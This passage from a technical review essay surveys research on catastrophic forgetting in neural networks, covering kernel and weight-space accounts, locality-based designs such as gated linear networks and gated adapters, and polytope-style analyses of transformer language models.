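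To explain this, they analysed a network with frozen layers in which only the decision layer trains. The change in an old photograph's scores is then a sum over the new photographs, each weighted by its error and by the product of its activations with the old photograph's. If the activations don't overlap, the old scores don't change and nothing is forgotten. Complete overlap is also harmless if the tasks agree, since training twice on the same task only reinforces it. Forgetting should be worst in between, where the tasks share features but use them differently. A network trained only on objects hasn't learned to represent animals differently, so learning animals changes features it used for objects in ways that conflict with the old task. A network trained on both kinds represents them separately, which protects what it learned about animals when it learns new objects.

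They confirmed the pattern by blending the images and labels of a dissimilar second task with those of the first in varying proportions. Forgetting was greatest for intermediate blends. Networks forgot less if their initial training included an "other" category of images from the remaining classes, which encouraged them to represent unfamiliar images differently from familiar ones.

Another of their experiments resembles the okapi case. A network learned six broad categories, including medium mammals, small mammals, large carnivores and vehicles. It then trained on the same categories, but with possums and raccoons in place of foxes and porcupines, and shrews and squirrels in place of hamsters and mice. Of the four categories whose contents stayed the same, the network forgot large carnivores most. By analogy, learning okapis is more likely to make a network forget giraffes than trucks.

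Studies with artificial tasks support this. In a teacher-student experiment, a network learns each task by imitating a fixed "teacher" network, so the experimenter can control how similar two tasks are. *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (2021) reports the most forgetting when the teachers' weights were moderately similar, and little when they were identical or unrelated. *Statistical Mechanical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2021) separates how similar the inputs are from how similar the rules connecting inputs to outputs are. Networks could avoid forgetting when the inputs overlapped little and the rules were very similar. This fits the formula, since damage requires both a shared unit and an error that pushes it the wrong way.

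In *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting* (2022), the student network has one unit specialised in the first task and one idle unit. When the second task was unrelated, the idle unit learned it and the specialised unit hardly changed. When the tasks were moderately similar, training partly reused the specialised unit. Greater similarity strengthened this tendency to reuse but reduced the forgetting that reuse caused. The overlap that matters therefore depends partly on the new training, so codes recorded beforehand can't fully predict it.

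Forgetting also depends on the size of the error. When Ramasesh and colleagues trained only the new outputs for up to five passes through the data before training the whole network, the network forgot less. They suggest that the freshly initialised outputs and the layers below otherwise adapt to each other. By the formula, this would do damage because random outputs make large errors, and the change at old inputs is proportional to the error.

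### Which layers change, and does width help?

The evidence mostly suggests that forgetting affects later layers more than early ones. Ramasesh and colleagues split the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, into two tasks of five and trained three kinds of network on one after the other. During the second task, activations in the early layers hardly changed, and freezing the earliest layers barely affected learning. Resetting the last layers to their weights from before the second task recovered much more accuracy on the first task than resetting the same number of early layers. This suggests that forgetting doesn't depend only on the number of shared units. If it did, early layers would probably be the worst affected, because photographs of very different things contain similar edges and colours.

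This is hard to explain from spline codes alone. It probably happens because both tasks use edges in much the same way, so the errors that reach the early layers don't conflict much, while later layers have to combine the same features into different classes. The formula for deeper networks can represent this kind of difference through δ, but a spline code doesn't record it.

*Measuring Representational Shifts in Continual Learning* (Kim, Kim and Sohn, 2025) tracked forgetting over 50 tasks, each with two classes of CIFAR-100 or five of ImageNet. After each task, it tested the network's features for the first task with a new linear classifier and recorded how much accuracy had dropped. In the last layer, the drop grew for about ten tasks and then levelled off, while the network still retained some information about the first task. The drop was larger and levelled off sooner in later layers.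 It took longer to level off in wider networks.

Kim and colleagues derive an upper bound with the same pattern for ReLU networks. Their derivation hardly uses boundaries. ReLU enters it through one constant, which measures how much ReLU shortens the activation vectors. The bound grows with the length of the longest activation vector in a layer, and in their networks this length increased steadily from layer to layer.

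Depth can worsen forgetting even in networks without boundaries, though boundary sweeps may add to the effect. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) treats features as directions and describes forgetting as features shrinking, rotating into one another, or no longer matching the weights that read them. In a small model with known features, tasks interfered little when they used separate features and a lot when they shared features but needed different ones for their answers. Adding purely linear layers, which create no boundaries, made forgetting worse in both cases.

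Masip and colleagues also studied a vision transformer, an image network built like a language model, as it learned CIFAR-10 two classes at a time. Old features shrank in the penultimate layer, but those in two earlier layers grew stronger. Ramasesh and colleagues had instead found that early layers stayed stable. Masip and colleagues call their result preliminary because the experiment was small.

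The evidence on width is mixed. Ramasesh and colleagues varied the number of parameters by about a factor of ten and found that wider networks were more accurate on both tasks but forgot almost as much as narrower ones. *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (Taheri, Ghosh and Mazumdar, 2026) reports in its review of earlier work that one group found more width always reduced forgetting, while another found that the benefit disappeared when training continued to convergence. A third group proposed that width helps only if training stops early, while the weights are still close to their starting values.

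That proposal fits the prediction that width reduces boundary sweeps but not interference. It would also explain the result of Ramasesh and colleagues, who trained their networks until they fitted the training images. But Taheri and colleagues derive a benefit of width for networks without boundaries, whose units output half the square of their weighted sum. Their bound on forgetting has three terms, and only one of them falls as the network gets wider. It is proportional to

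(learning rate × steps per task)² × (number of tasks)² / √width

Another term shrinks as the number of training examples grows, because noise averages out in a larger sample and disturbs unrelated tasks less. So width alone can't remove forgetting, and if a wider network forgets less, that isn't evidence that fewer boundaries crossed the old inputs.

### Forgetting in weight space

We can also describe forgetting in terms of the network's weights, since they alone determine whether it still performs an old task. For each task, there is a set of weight settings that classify all its training examples correctly and with some margin. The network forgets the task when its weights leave that set.

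*Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Schliserman, Buzaglo and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise for a class of networks that includes ReLU networks of any depth without biases. Training includes a penalty on the distance from the previous weights. As this penalty becomes extremely weak, training moves the weights, up to an overall rescaling, to the nearest point in the new task's set. If that point lies outside the old task's set, the network has forgotten something. In a linear model the sets are convex, and cycling through the tasks leads to weights that suit all of them, if such weights exist. In deeper networks the sets may not be convex. The paper gives an example with four parameters and two tasks in which training can fail to reach weights that suit both, and forgetting can be catastrophic.

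This account has advantages over polytopes. All the layers can change, steps need not be small, and the theorem doesn't depend on how many codes change along the way. But it is less useful for predicting which giraffe photographs a network will mislabel, because the sets are too complicated to compute for a large network.

Simpler measures in weight space can be poor guides to forgetting. *What to Preserve, Where to Adapt* (2026) studies a network that outlines structures in gynecological scans, and lets progressively more of its layers train on a second collection of scans. Forgetting depended far more on where the weights changed than on how much they changed on average. It ranged from about zero to 0.64 on a scale where 1 is a perfect score, while the average movement of the weights ranged only from 0.0043 to 0.0056. One increase in the number of trainable layers raised forgetting from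 0.018 to 0.271.

More refined measures compare the change in each weight with the weight's original value or its importance to the old task. For large language models, *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning* (2025) identifies the overlap between the changes and the original weights as a key factor in forgetting. Khilar objects that the importance scores used in standard methods ignore which region of the input space the old task occupied. This is a fair objection to those scores, but some other accounts based on weights do depend on the old inputs. These include the sets of Schliserman and colleagues and the method that physicists and computer scientists have developed furthest, which uses kernels.

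### Kernels

A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. The relevant one here is the neural tangent kernel, which takes the rate at which the output changes with each parameter, multiplies the rates for the two inputs, and adds up the products:

K(x, x′) = Σ over parameters [rate at x × rate at x′]

For a small step, the change in f(x) is ηe × K(x, x′). For a network with one hidden layer, this kernel is the sum over shared units at the beginning of this section. The kernel account therefore includes everything the polytope picture predicts about interference through shared units. It also covers smooth units, convolutional layers and output biases, and it keeps the sizes and signs that a spline code discards.

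Kernels also make it possible to add up the effects of many steps. Störk proves an exact result for a network with frozen layers and a linear output that has learned task A perfectly. If training on task B changes the output weights by Δ, the loss on task A rises by

½ΔᵀΣ_AΔ

where Σ_A is the average of h(x)h(x)ᵀ over the inputs of task A. This equals half the average squared change in the output on those inputs. Only the part of Δ that lies in the old task's active subspace, the directions in which its activations extend, causes any forgetting. If task A consists only of the input a, whose activations are (0.5, 0, 0), changing the outgoing weight of h₂ costs nothing.

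Activations and errors are a better guide to forgetting than the number of shared units. Suppose every input of task A has the activations (1, 1), and task B has one example at (1, 0) with an error of 1 and another at (0, 1) with an error of −1. Each new example shares a unit with the old ones, but a gradient step on both examples together changes the two output weights by equal and opposite amounts, so the output for task A stays the same. A code can rule out interference, but when units are shared, it doesn't determine whether any damage follows.

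Störk's formula predicted the forgetting of each earlier task almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.999) on pairs of handwritten digits, with a frozen layer of 300 random ReLU features. It also shows that some conflicts between tasks can't be resolved without doing worse on one of them. In one artificial example, ordinary training raised the loss on task A by 13.94. Restricting the update to directions that task A didn't use prevented this, but left a loss of 13.94 on task B.

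A similar account predicts which facts a language model will forget. According to *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), teaching a model that a place called Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece, because the model represents the two names similarly. Teaching it the same fact about a random string of characters hardly affects Milan. In the experiments, the overlap between the representations of new and known names before training correctly ranked four kinds of new name by how much forgetting they caused. The account also predicts that a model is less likely to forget a fact it was confident of, which corresponds to a giraffe photograph far from the border of its class.

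The kernel account is weakest when all layers are trained. In that setting, Störk's prediction correlated with the measured forgetting at 0.93 to 0.95 for shallow networks at moderate learning rates, but only at 0.2 to 0.4 for deeper ones. Störk restores a correlation of 1.00 by averaging the curvature of the old task's loss along the line between the weights before and after training. But this requires knowing the final weights and measuring the old loss along that line, so it can explain forgetting afterwards but can't forecast it.

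Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability*, follow the changing weights instead. At each step they compare the gradients of the old and new tasks, and they bound the rise in the old task's training loss by

−(accumulated agreement between the gradients) + (a term that grows with the squared learning rates)

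The proof doesn't assume any particular architecture, but it does assume that gradients change gradually as the weights change. In a ReLU network, the gradient for a unit's incoming weights jumps when the unit's boundary crosses an example. The proof therefore doesn't strictly cover boundary sweeps, although a network with many units may behave almost as if it were smooth.

Boundary sweeps are thus where polytopes have the best chance of explaining forgetting that kernels don't explain. The low correlations in deeper networks don't show that sweeps are responsible, since activations and kernels can also change while every code stays the same. An experiment could test whether they are by recording the kernel between old and new photographs before training, then counting how many digits of each old photograph's code change during training. If, among giraffe photographs with the same predicted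 interference, the network more often forgot those whose codes had changed more, that would be evidence that boundary sweeps contribute to forgetting beyond what the kernel predicts.

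## Tests with networks whose regions are fixed or local

If shared units and moving boundaries cause forgetting, a network should forget less when its boundaries are fixed and distant inputs use different weights. Researchers have built several networks like this, mainly to reduce forgetting. Most of these designs change other things too, so less forgetting isn't necessarily evidence for the polytope account.

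### A neuron with fixed boundaries

*Gated Linear Networks* (Veness, Lattimore and colleagues, 2019) describes a network in which every neuron estimates the same probability, such as the probability that a photograph shows a giraffe. Each neuron combines the estimates from the previous layer into a new one. Unlike a ReLU unit, it has several lists of weights, and the photograph's position in input space determines which list it uses.

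Suppose the inputs have two coordinates and a neuron's two boundaries are the horizontal and vertical axes. (In the real networks, the boundaries have random directions.) The axes divide the plane into four regions, each with its own list of weights. The input (0.3, 0.3) selects the list for the upper right region. The neuron converts each incoming probability p to its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), multiplies the log-odds by the selected weights and adds up the products. It converts the sum s back to a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). If the incoming probabilities are 0.7 and 0.6 and both weights are 0.5, the log-odds are 0.85 and 0.41, s is 0.63, and the neuron outputs 0.65.

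The neuron's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. A gradient step adds to each weight in the selected list

learning rate × (right answer − output) × log-odds

where the right answer is 1 for yes and 0 for no. If it is yes and the learning rate is 0.1, the weights become 0.53 and 0.51, and the output rises to 0.66. The other three lists stay exactly as they were. In the toy ReLU network, a training step on (0.3, 0.3) changed the output at (0.5, −1) because h₁ was on at both points. Here (0.5, −1) lies in the lower right region, so the neuron still gives the same output there for the same incoming probabilities.

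Every neuron in every layer learns directly from the right answer in this way, so no error signal has to travel back through the layers. The loss is also convex in the selected weights, so a single neuron can't get stuck in a poor local minimum.

Each layer's conversion to log-odds cancels the previous layer's conversion to probabilities. As long as every neuron selects the same list of weights, the network therefore multiplies the log-odds of its first inputs by a chain of matrices, much as a ReLU network does inside a polytope. But every neuron compares the original input with its boundaries, so they are flat at every depth. Training never moves them, so boundary sweeps are impossible, and two inputs can interfere only through neurons where they select the same list.

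A randomly oriented boundary through the origin separates two inputs with a probability equal to the angle between them divided by 180°. If each neuron has six such boundaries, perpendicular inputs select the same list in about one neuron in 64, and inputs 30° apart in about one in three. Veness and colleagues plotted the effect of a single training step on a noisy exclusive-or problem. The output changed most in the polytope that contained the training example, and less in polytopes separated from it by more boundaries. In this design, unlike in an ordinary ReLU network, comparing the codes of two inputs is therefore a reasonable guide to how much training on one interferes with the other.

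### The comparison with elastic weight consolidation

Veness and colleagues tested forgetting on a sequence of eight shuffled-digit tasks. They compared their gated linear network with an ordinary ReLU network, trained with and without elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Unlike the gated linear network, EWC requires the boundaries between tasks to be specified.

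With one pass through each task's data, the gated network learned new tasks and retained old ones better than an ordinary network trained with EWC. The EWC network did better only when it had ten passes. The ordinary network without EWC was substantially worse in all the tests. The 2019 paper describes the gated network's resistance to forgetting as comparable to EWC's, while the 2021 version of *Gated Linear Networks* describes it as "almost on par".

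This is what the polytope account predicts, but the two systems differed in much more than their boundaries. Each gated neuron has its own loss and doesn't learn features for later layers to use. The gated system also had about 52 million weights (ten networks of 126 neurons, with 64 lists of weights per neuron), while the ReLU network had about a million (layers of 1,000, 250 and 10 units). The extra weights might reduce forgetting by themselves. *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2021) reports that wider networks forget less, although other evidence on width is mixed. A fairer test would give a ReLU network the same number of weights, or assign the lists of weights to inputs at random instead of by position.

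Tests with shuffled pixels also favour this design. According to *Extending Gated Linear Networks for Continual Learning* (Munari, 2022), images shuffled in different ways are almost perpendicular, so they rarely select the same lists.

### When the data move and the boundaries don't

Munari's experiments are a better test of the polytope account because they changed the scaling of the data and kept the network the same. The random boundaries pass close to the origin, so most miss data far from it, as in Norton's experiments. Every input then selects the same list, and the neuron becomes linear. The usual remedy is to subtract each pixel's average and divide by its standard deviation.

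In continual learning, these averages aren't known in advance, so Veness and colleagues updated them as the data arrived. Munari compared this with fixed scaling, calculated beforehand from all the tasks. With running averages, accuracy on the first shuffled task fell from 94.5 to 89.5% by the end of the eighth task, and accuracy on the second fell from 94.2 to 92.7%. Accuracy on each of the later tasks fell by less than one percentage point. With fixed scaling, the network showed no sign of forgetting.

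As the running averages change, an old image moves relative to the boundaries and can end up in a region whose weights the network learned from other images. This is the reverse of a boundary sweep, since the image moves across the boundary, and it is probably the clearest evidence that such crossings can cause forgetting. The averages change most during the first tasks, which explains why the network forgot those tasks most. However, rescaling an image may also have changed the neurons' inputs, so some of the forgetting could have occurred without any change of region.

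Fixed scaling didn't prevent forgetting when the tasks were more alike. Munari also trained networks on pairs of ordinary digits, 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on, with the even digit always labelled 0 and the odd digit 1. Each neuron had 12 boundaries and 4,096 lists. Accuracy on the third pair, 4 and 5, fell from 98.2% to 96.6% after the fourth pair and to 87.5% after the last pair, 8 and 9. Munari suggests that images from the last pair lay so close to those from the third that the neurons used the same weights for both. A handwritten 4 often looks like a 9, and the two have opposite labels, so this fits the earlier finding that forgetting is worst when similar inputs need different answers.

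Munari then replaced the random boundaries with prototypes, which are example points that each neuron stores. An input selects the weights of the nearest prototype, so the regions form a Voronoi diagram. In one version, neurons add a prototype when a new input is far from all the existing ones. On the shuffled digits, this version's accuracy on the first task fell from 94.9% to 94.7%, without any scaling. On the pairs of digits, accuracy on 4 and 5 still fell from 99.5% to 92.9%.

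Growing the diagram can also cause sweeps, because a new cell takes space from old ones. In the growing version, each neuron ignores a random part of the input so that the neurons differ. When Munari lowered the ignored proportion from 70% to 30%, accuracy on 0 and 1 fell from 100% to 74.4% after the third pair of digits, rose to 94.0% after the fourth, and ended at 87.7%. Munari attributes this to similarity between the tasks. Some of the old digits may have fallen into new cells, but the experiment didn't record which cells they fell into.

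### Curves that change only near the data

A spline can be local in a different way. Suppose a curve is a sum of triangular bumps centred at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, each reaching zero at its neighbours' centres, and training adjusts only the heights of the bumps. An example at 1.3 lies under the bumps centred at 1 and 2, so a training step changes only those two heights. The curve then changes only between 0 and 3, whereas a single ReLU unit can't confine a change to a bounded interval.

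The learned curves in Kolmogorov-Arnold networks are of this kind, but with smoother bumps. A finer grid makes each bump narrower. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* proves that an old task loses nothing if no curve is ever nonzero for both old and new inputs. This condition is hard to meet, partly because each curve also includes a base function that need not be local. When the ranges do overlap, the paper bounds the forgetting of task i after task j by

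C × Δ × Σ over layers [number of curves × steepness]

where C is the largest possible loss and Δ is the length of the greatest overlap on any one curve.

The paper tested this with sums of small numbers. The network learned to add 1 to each digit in the first task, 2 in the second, and so on up to 5. With ordinary decimal numbers, it forgot earlier tasks, but less on finer grids. After all five tasks, the loss on the first had risen by 0.68 with 10 grid intervals and by 0.57 with 20. When one task followed another, the ratio of forgetting to overlap was nearly constant for each grid size, for instance 0.72 to 0.77 with 10 intervals. The paper takes this as evidence that forgetting is proportional to overlap. But overlap hardly varied within a grid size, so almost any smooth relationship would have given a similar result.

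With binary numbers, forgetting stayed below one millionth. Locality is unlikely to be the reason, because the tasks shared the same rule and many of the same inputs. The network processed one pair of bits at a time, together with a carried bit, so it received only eight different inputs. Training on the first task greatly reduced the loss on the other four, so later training mostly agreed with what the network had already learned.

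The advantage was less consistent for images and text. On CIFAR-10, with up to eight training examples per task, a small image network with these curves kept 100% accuracy on its first two classes after learning two more. A comparable network with ordinary layers and EWC fell to about 80%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a more varied collection, the ordinary network did better.

The paper also used both designs to teach new facts to the language models Llama 2-7B and 13B, through small sets of extra weights called adapters. After five rounds of facts, the model with spline adapters retained the earlier facts better in 9 of 16 comparisons with smaller adapters and in 13 of 16 with larger ones. The spline adapters had about ten times as many parameters, which may explain some of this.

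According to the paper, forgetting grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in which the data vary. Its formula makes forgetting proportional to r^(dᵢ + dⱼ), where dᵢ and dⱼ are the dimensions of the two tasks and r is the radius of the range in which a curve is active. This grows with dimension only if r is greater than 1, and it shrinks if r is less than 1. For its experiments, the paper also defines dimension as the logarithm of the number of pixels times the number of values each can take, which describes the file format more than the variety of the images.

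A simpler reason why these networks lose their locality in high dimensions is that each curve in the first layer depends on just one coordinate. If a photograph of an okapi and a photograph of a truck have the same brightness in the top left pixel, they use the same part of that pixel's curve, even if every other pixel differs. To make changes local in all coordinates at once, a network would need a separate weight for each cell of a grid. With ten intervals per coordinate, that takes 100 weights for two coordinates, but 10⁷⁸⁴ for an image of 784 pixels.

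*Analysis of catastrophic interference with application to spline neural architectures* (2024), a master's dissertation at the University of Pretoria, defines distal interference as a change in a model's output far from the training data. It proves that a uniformly trainable model (roughly, one whose output training can adjust at every input) must be exponentially large to avoid distal interference entirely. The dissertation proposes ABEL-Spline, a spline network of manageable size that limits distal interference but doesn't remove it, and concludes that this isn't enough for continual learning. *Distal Interference* (2024), a paper on the same work, conjectures that continual learning with any model of manageable size also requires changes to the training data or training algorithm.

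### Making only the update local

One way around this result is to leave the network as it is and restrict where a new update applies. *Local Support Learning* (Ben-Kish, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with six classes of points in a plane. A linear classifier first learned four of the classes perfectly, but further training on the other two badly deformed the borders between the first four.

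This classifier has no ReLU units, so its whole input space is one polytope. All inputs use the same weights, so training on new points changes the scores of nearly all the old ones. Forgetting therefore doesn't require polytope boundaries. Ben-Kish and colleagues then froze the classifier and used an adapter to learn the new classes. A gate turned the adapter on only for inputs within a fixed distance of a training point from those classes. The combined classifier labelled all six classes correctly, and its borders changed only near the new points.

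The version for language models attaches an adapter and a gate to each weight matrix. Storing every training point would take too much memory, so each gate summarises the new task's activations as a mixture of Gaussians. It fits a second mixture to activations from a small sample of general text, and turns on the adapter when an activation fits the new task's mixture better. The old weights never change, so the model computes exactly what it did before when all the adapters are off.

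Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7 billion parameters, was trained on translation into Igbo, chemistry and cybersecurity, then tested on how much of its ability in mathematics, programming and following instructions it had kept. In a test of the method's components, the model kept 76.6% of its original score without gates and 96.6% with them. Averaging each gate's decisions over neighbouring tokens raised this to 98.8%. When the model learned the three tasks one after another, adapters without gates lost 44% of the old abilities after the first task, while the gated model kept them throughout.

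Another experiment changed only the type of gate. One alternative opened within a certain distance of stored examples. It preserved old abilities as well as the bell-shaped clouds did, but needed 5.67 gigabytes of memory instead of 13.8 megabytes. The other was a small neural network trained to distinguish the new task's activations from those produced by general text. It recognised the new task's activations slightly better, but it opened much more often on the old tasks, and the model forgot considerably more. Its training did not guarantee that it would stay closed on activations unlike any it had trained on.

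These results are strong evidence that keeping updates local prevents forgetting, but much weaker evidence for the polytope account, because the gates don't use spline codes and their regions have curved edges. The same results would follow from the kernel account, in which an update causes no forgetting if it leaves the output at old inputs unchanged.

### Protecting a region of input space

Khilar's method, Stefan-CL, lets all the weights change but protects the part of the input space where old data lay. After each task, it saves a copy of the classifier. During the next task, it picks random points in the input space and penalises any difference between the classifier's output and the copy's at points inside the protected region. A second network estimates how far each point is from the region's edge. Once the classifier has learned the task, the region expands to include the new data.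 Khilar took the equations from the physics of freezing, treating old knowledge as the frozen region.

The tests used five tasks in a plane, each on a ring around the previous one. Points in alternating quadrants had opposite labels, and the quadrants were rotated a little further on each ring, so the tasks' labeling rules conflicted. Ordinary training ended with an average accuracy of 51% and forgetting of 0.60. Stefan-CL reached 92% accuracy with forgetting of 0.02. EWC reached 72% accuracy, and a network trained on all five tasks together reached 95%. Replay, which trains again on stored examples, reached 94% but had slightly more forgetting than Stefan-CL.

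The classifier in this experiment was an ordinary ReLU network with two layers of 128 units. Its units could respond to both old and new rings, and its boundaries could move. It still forgot almost nothing, so shared units and moving boundaries are not enough to cause forgetting when training also corrects the output at old inputs. The method is in effect a form of replay that uses random points and the saved copy's outputs.

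Random points cover the protected region well in two dimensions, but in a space of photographs nearly all of them would be images of noise, and Khilar hasn't tested the method there. The method failed when the old data formed two separate regions that should have grown and merged. The second network could represent the correct shape, but when the method was used to move the edge, the protected region shrank to almost nothing within one stage.

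### What locality costs

Protecting old answers makes it harder to learn new ones. In Khilar's method, a setting called latent heat slows the growth of the protected region. The table shows the effect of increasing the latent heat.

| Latent heat | Share of the old region protected | Forgetting | Plasticity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.020 | 0.939 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.086 | 0.982 |
| 8 | 0.53 | 0.206 | 0.988 |

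Locality also limits how much a network can reuse what it has learned. *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning* (Hiratani, 2024) describes similarity between tasks as both an opportunity to transfer knowledge and a risk of interference. In a gated linear network, perpendicular inputs rarely select the same weights, so training on one does little to harm or help the other. If okapi photographs fell in regions that no earlier photograph had reached, most of the weights they selected would still have their starting values. In the binary addition experiment, by contrast, the network succeeded because the first task taught it most of what it needed for the others.

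Local Support Learning avoids part of this problem. The old weights remain active for new inputs, so the adapter can build on everything the model has already learned, and models with gates learned new tasks about as well as models without them. But the gate can also prevent new training from helping with old tasks. If training on okapis taught the network to handle poor lighting, its accuracy on poorly lit giraffes would not improve unless the giraffes' activations opened the gate.

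All these methods also need to define "near". Ben-Kish and colleagues divide a gate's errors into new inputs that it rejects and inputs outside the new data that it accepts. Training on the new data can reduce the first kind of error but provides no information about the second. If a gate opens within a certain radius of stored examples, a small radius leaves gaps between them, and a large one includes more of the surrounding space. Choosing the radius gets harder as the number of dimensions grows. Making a ball's radius 10% larger increases its area by 21% in a plane, but multiplies its volume by about 40 billion in 256 dimensions, the number their language model gates use. Real activations occupy only a small part of that space, which is presumably why the gates work as well as they do. Even so, the gates opened on about 16% of the tokens from old tasks before averaging and 5% afterward.

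The space in which a method measures distance also matters. When Ben-Kish and colleagues replaced all the gates with a single one before the model's first layer, the model improved only 50 to 77% as much on new tasks. Gates throughout the model could use features its layers had already learned. But if okapis and giraffes produce the same activations, no gate can open for okapis and stay closed for giraffes.

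## Polytopes in language models

Local Support Learning uses gates to make a language model treat some tokens differently from others. Language models already do this through attention, which makes the processing of each token depend on the text before it. Attention lets a model pick up a new concept from a prompt without changing its weights. It is also the main reason a language model has no exact polytopes.

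### What breaks the exact picture

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of activations, called the state, for each token of the text, and every layer updates each state in two steps. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward block, a small ordinary network, then processes each token's state separately. After the last layer, the decision layer scores every token in the vocabulary on how likely it is to come next.

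To update a token, the attention block scores how well the token's state matches the state of each token so far, including itself. It converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and outputs a weighted average of lists of numbers computed from the states. Both the weights and the lists depend on the states, so attention multiplies activations by each other, whereas a ReLU network multiplies them only by fixed numbers.

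Suppose each state is a single number, the match between two tokens is the product of their states, and the weights are proportional to the exponentials of the matches. If the earlier token's state is 2 and the current token's state is 0, 1 or 2, the block outputs 1, 1.73 or 2. An affine function with the same outputs at 0 and 2 would output 1.5 at 1. The block's output follows a smooth curve, so dividing the input space into smaller regions would not make it exactly affine in each one.

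Simplifying attention can bring back affine maps. *Geometric Capacity of Transformers* (2026) holds the other tokens fixed and divides the current token's possible states by which token they match best. This produces a power diagram, whose regions can be counted much as in a ReLU network. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) instead fixes the attention weights, and other factors that vary with the input, at their values for one text. The resulting linear map reproduces the model's output for that text almost exactly. But these factors change with the text, so the map applies only at a single point rather than across a region.

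Normalisation causes another problem. Many models use RMSNorm, a form of layer normalisation that leaves out the mean and the shift (*Large Language Models*, 2026). It divides a state by the root mean square of its entries. According to *Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation* (Balestriero, Cosentino and Shekkizhar, 2023), this rescaling can't move a state into another region in models such as Llama 2, because their feed-forward units have no biases and so all their boundaries pass through the origin.

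However, the feed-forward block adds its output to the state as it was before rescaling, which bends the boundaries of later layers. Suppose a state has two entries, a and b, and a block adds −b/r to the first. A later unit that reads only the first entry switches where a = b/r. Its boundary passes through (1, 1), (0.5, 0.19) and (−1, −1), which don't lie on a straight line.

The units are also smooth, so they have only soft codes. Units in Llama models multiply their gated output by a second weighted sum of the same inputs, so they would be quadratic within each region even with a ReLU gate.

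Each feed-forward block still divides its input space in a fixed, approximate way. The weights set the boundaries, which are the same for every text, and attention determines where a token's state falls among them. Balestriero and colleagues describe which points the state can reach. A transformer runs several copies of attention, called heads, in parallel. Each head outputs an average, so its output lies in the smallest convex shape that contains the lists it averages. The attention block then adds the heads' outputs together. The feed-forward boundaries cut through these shapes, whose corners depend on the text.

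### A cell for every token

Ma and Wolfinger try to connect regions to meanings by starting at the decision layer, where the division is exact. This division is a power diagram with one cell for each token, and they define a concept as a cell. A category is a union of cells, so "pet" would consist of the cells for "dog", "cat", "bird" and so on. A flat surface can always separate two cells, because both are convex, but whether it can separate two categories depends on the diagram's centres and weights. Linear programming can check this.

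This definition is exact but narrow. The cell for "dog" contains the states after which the model would write "dog" next, which aren't necessarily the states in which it is processing something about dogs. "Paris" with a space before it has a different cell from "Paris" without one. If a model splits "okapi" into several tokens, the word has no cell of its own.

To extend the labels to earlier layers, Ma and Wolfinger first consider a text of one token. That token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is always 1 and the attention block is a linear map. If the units are piecewise linear and there is no normalisation, the whole network is piecewise affine. Each region then gets the label of the output cell that its states reach. A region that leads to several output cells has to be divided further.

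They replace smooth units with small ReLU networks that closely approximate them on a given dataset. Many different replacements would work, each with its own linear pieces, so the individual regions partly depend on an arbitrary choice. They argue that the rescaling in normalisation leaves a state in its region, but this doesn't keep the boundaries of later layers flat.

In a longer text, the other tokens shift the state at every layer by

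Δ = (actual attention output) − (attention output if the token attended only to itself)

The state would keep its label to the end without this shift, which may move it into a region with a different label. Ma and Wolfinger call this inter-region transport. The state then continues through the same network until the next layer's attention shifts it again.

Their Geometric Lens finds the label of a state at any layer. In the remaining layers, it sets the token's attention to itself to 1 and its attention to all other tokens to 0, then runs those layers and records the token with the highest score. It requires no training or polytopes, because the remaining layers can run with their usual smooth units and normalisation. The label is the token the model would produce if the rest of the text stopped influencing the state at that layer. Ma and Wolfinger consider this the exact concept that the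 state encodes. That is a stronger claim, because training doesn't prepare a network for having its attention cut off this way.

### Animals against plants

Ma and Wolfinger first tested whether cells define concepts better than two alternatives do. One alternative represents a word by its output weights after "whitening", a rescaling that equalises their variation in all directions. The other uses the model's final state for the word. For each definition, they trained a linear classifier to tell two categories apart and measured its error on other words. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of this error over 500 random samples of words.

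| Model | Categories | Cells | Whitened weights | Final states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | animals, plants | 0.111 ± 0.052 | 0.121 ± 0.053 | 0.145 ± 0.060 |
| Phi-2 | events, cognition | 0.180 ± 0.021 | 0.213 ± 0.022 | 0.192 ± 0.021 |
| Gemma-2-2B | animals, plants | 0.108 ± 0.024 | 0.087 ± 0.020 | 0.148 ± 0.024 |
| Gemma-2-2B | events, cognition | 0.206 ± 0.022 | 0.218 ± 0.021 | 0.226 ± 0.021 |
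| Pythia-70M | animals, plants | 0.179 ± 0.062 | 0.167 ± 0.058 | 0.196 ± 0.067 |
| Pythia-70M | events, cognition | 0.193 ± 0.020 | 0.241 ± 0.022 | 0.251 ± 0.024 |
| Gemma-3-270M | animals, plants | 0.128 ± 0.038 | 0.101 ± 0.031 | 0.120 ± 0.035 |
| Gemma-3-270M | events, cognition | 0.198 ± 0.022 | 0.237 ± 0.023 | 0.242 ± 0.025 |

Cells had the lowest error for events and cognition in all four models, but for animals and plants only in Phi-2. Each animal and plant sample had 40 words of each kind, and 32 of the 80 were used for testing, so one word changes a sample's error by 0.031. In Phi-2, cells beat whitened weights by 0.010, or about a third of a word per sample. Averaging over 500 samples makes the means fairly precise, but all the samples came from the same 93 animals and 48 plants.

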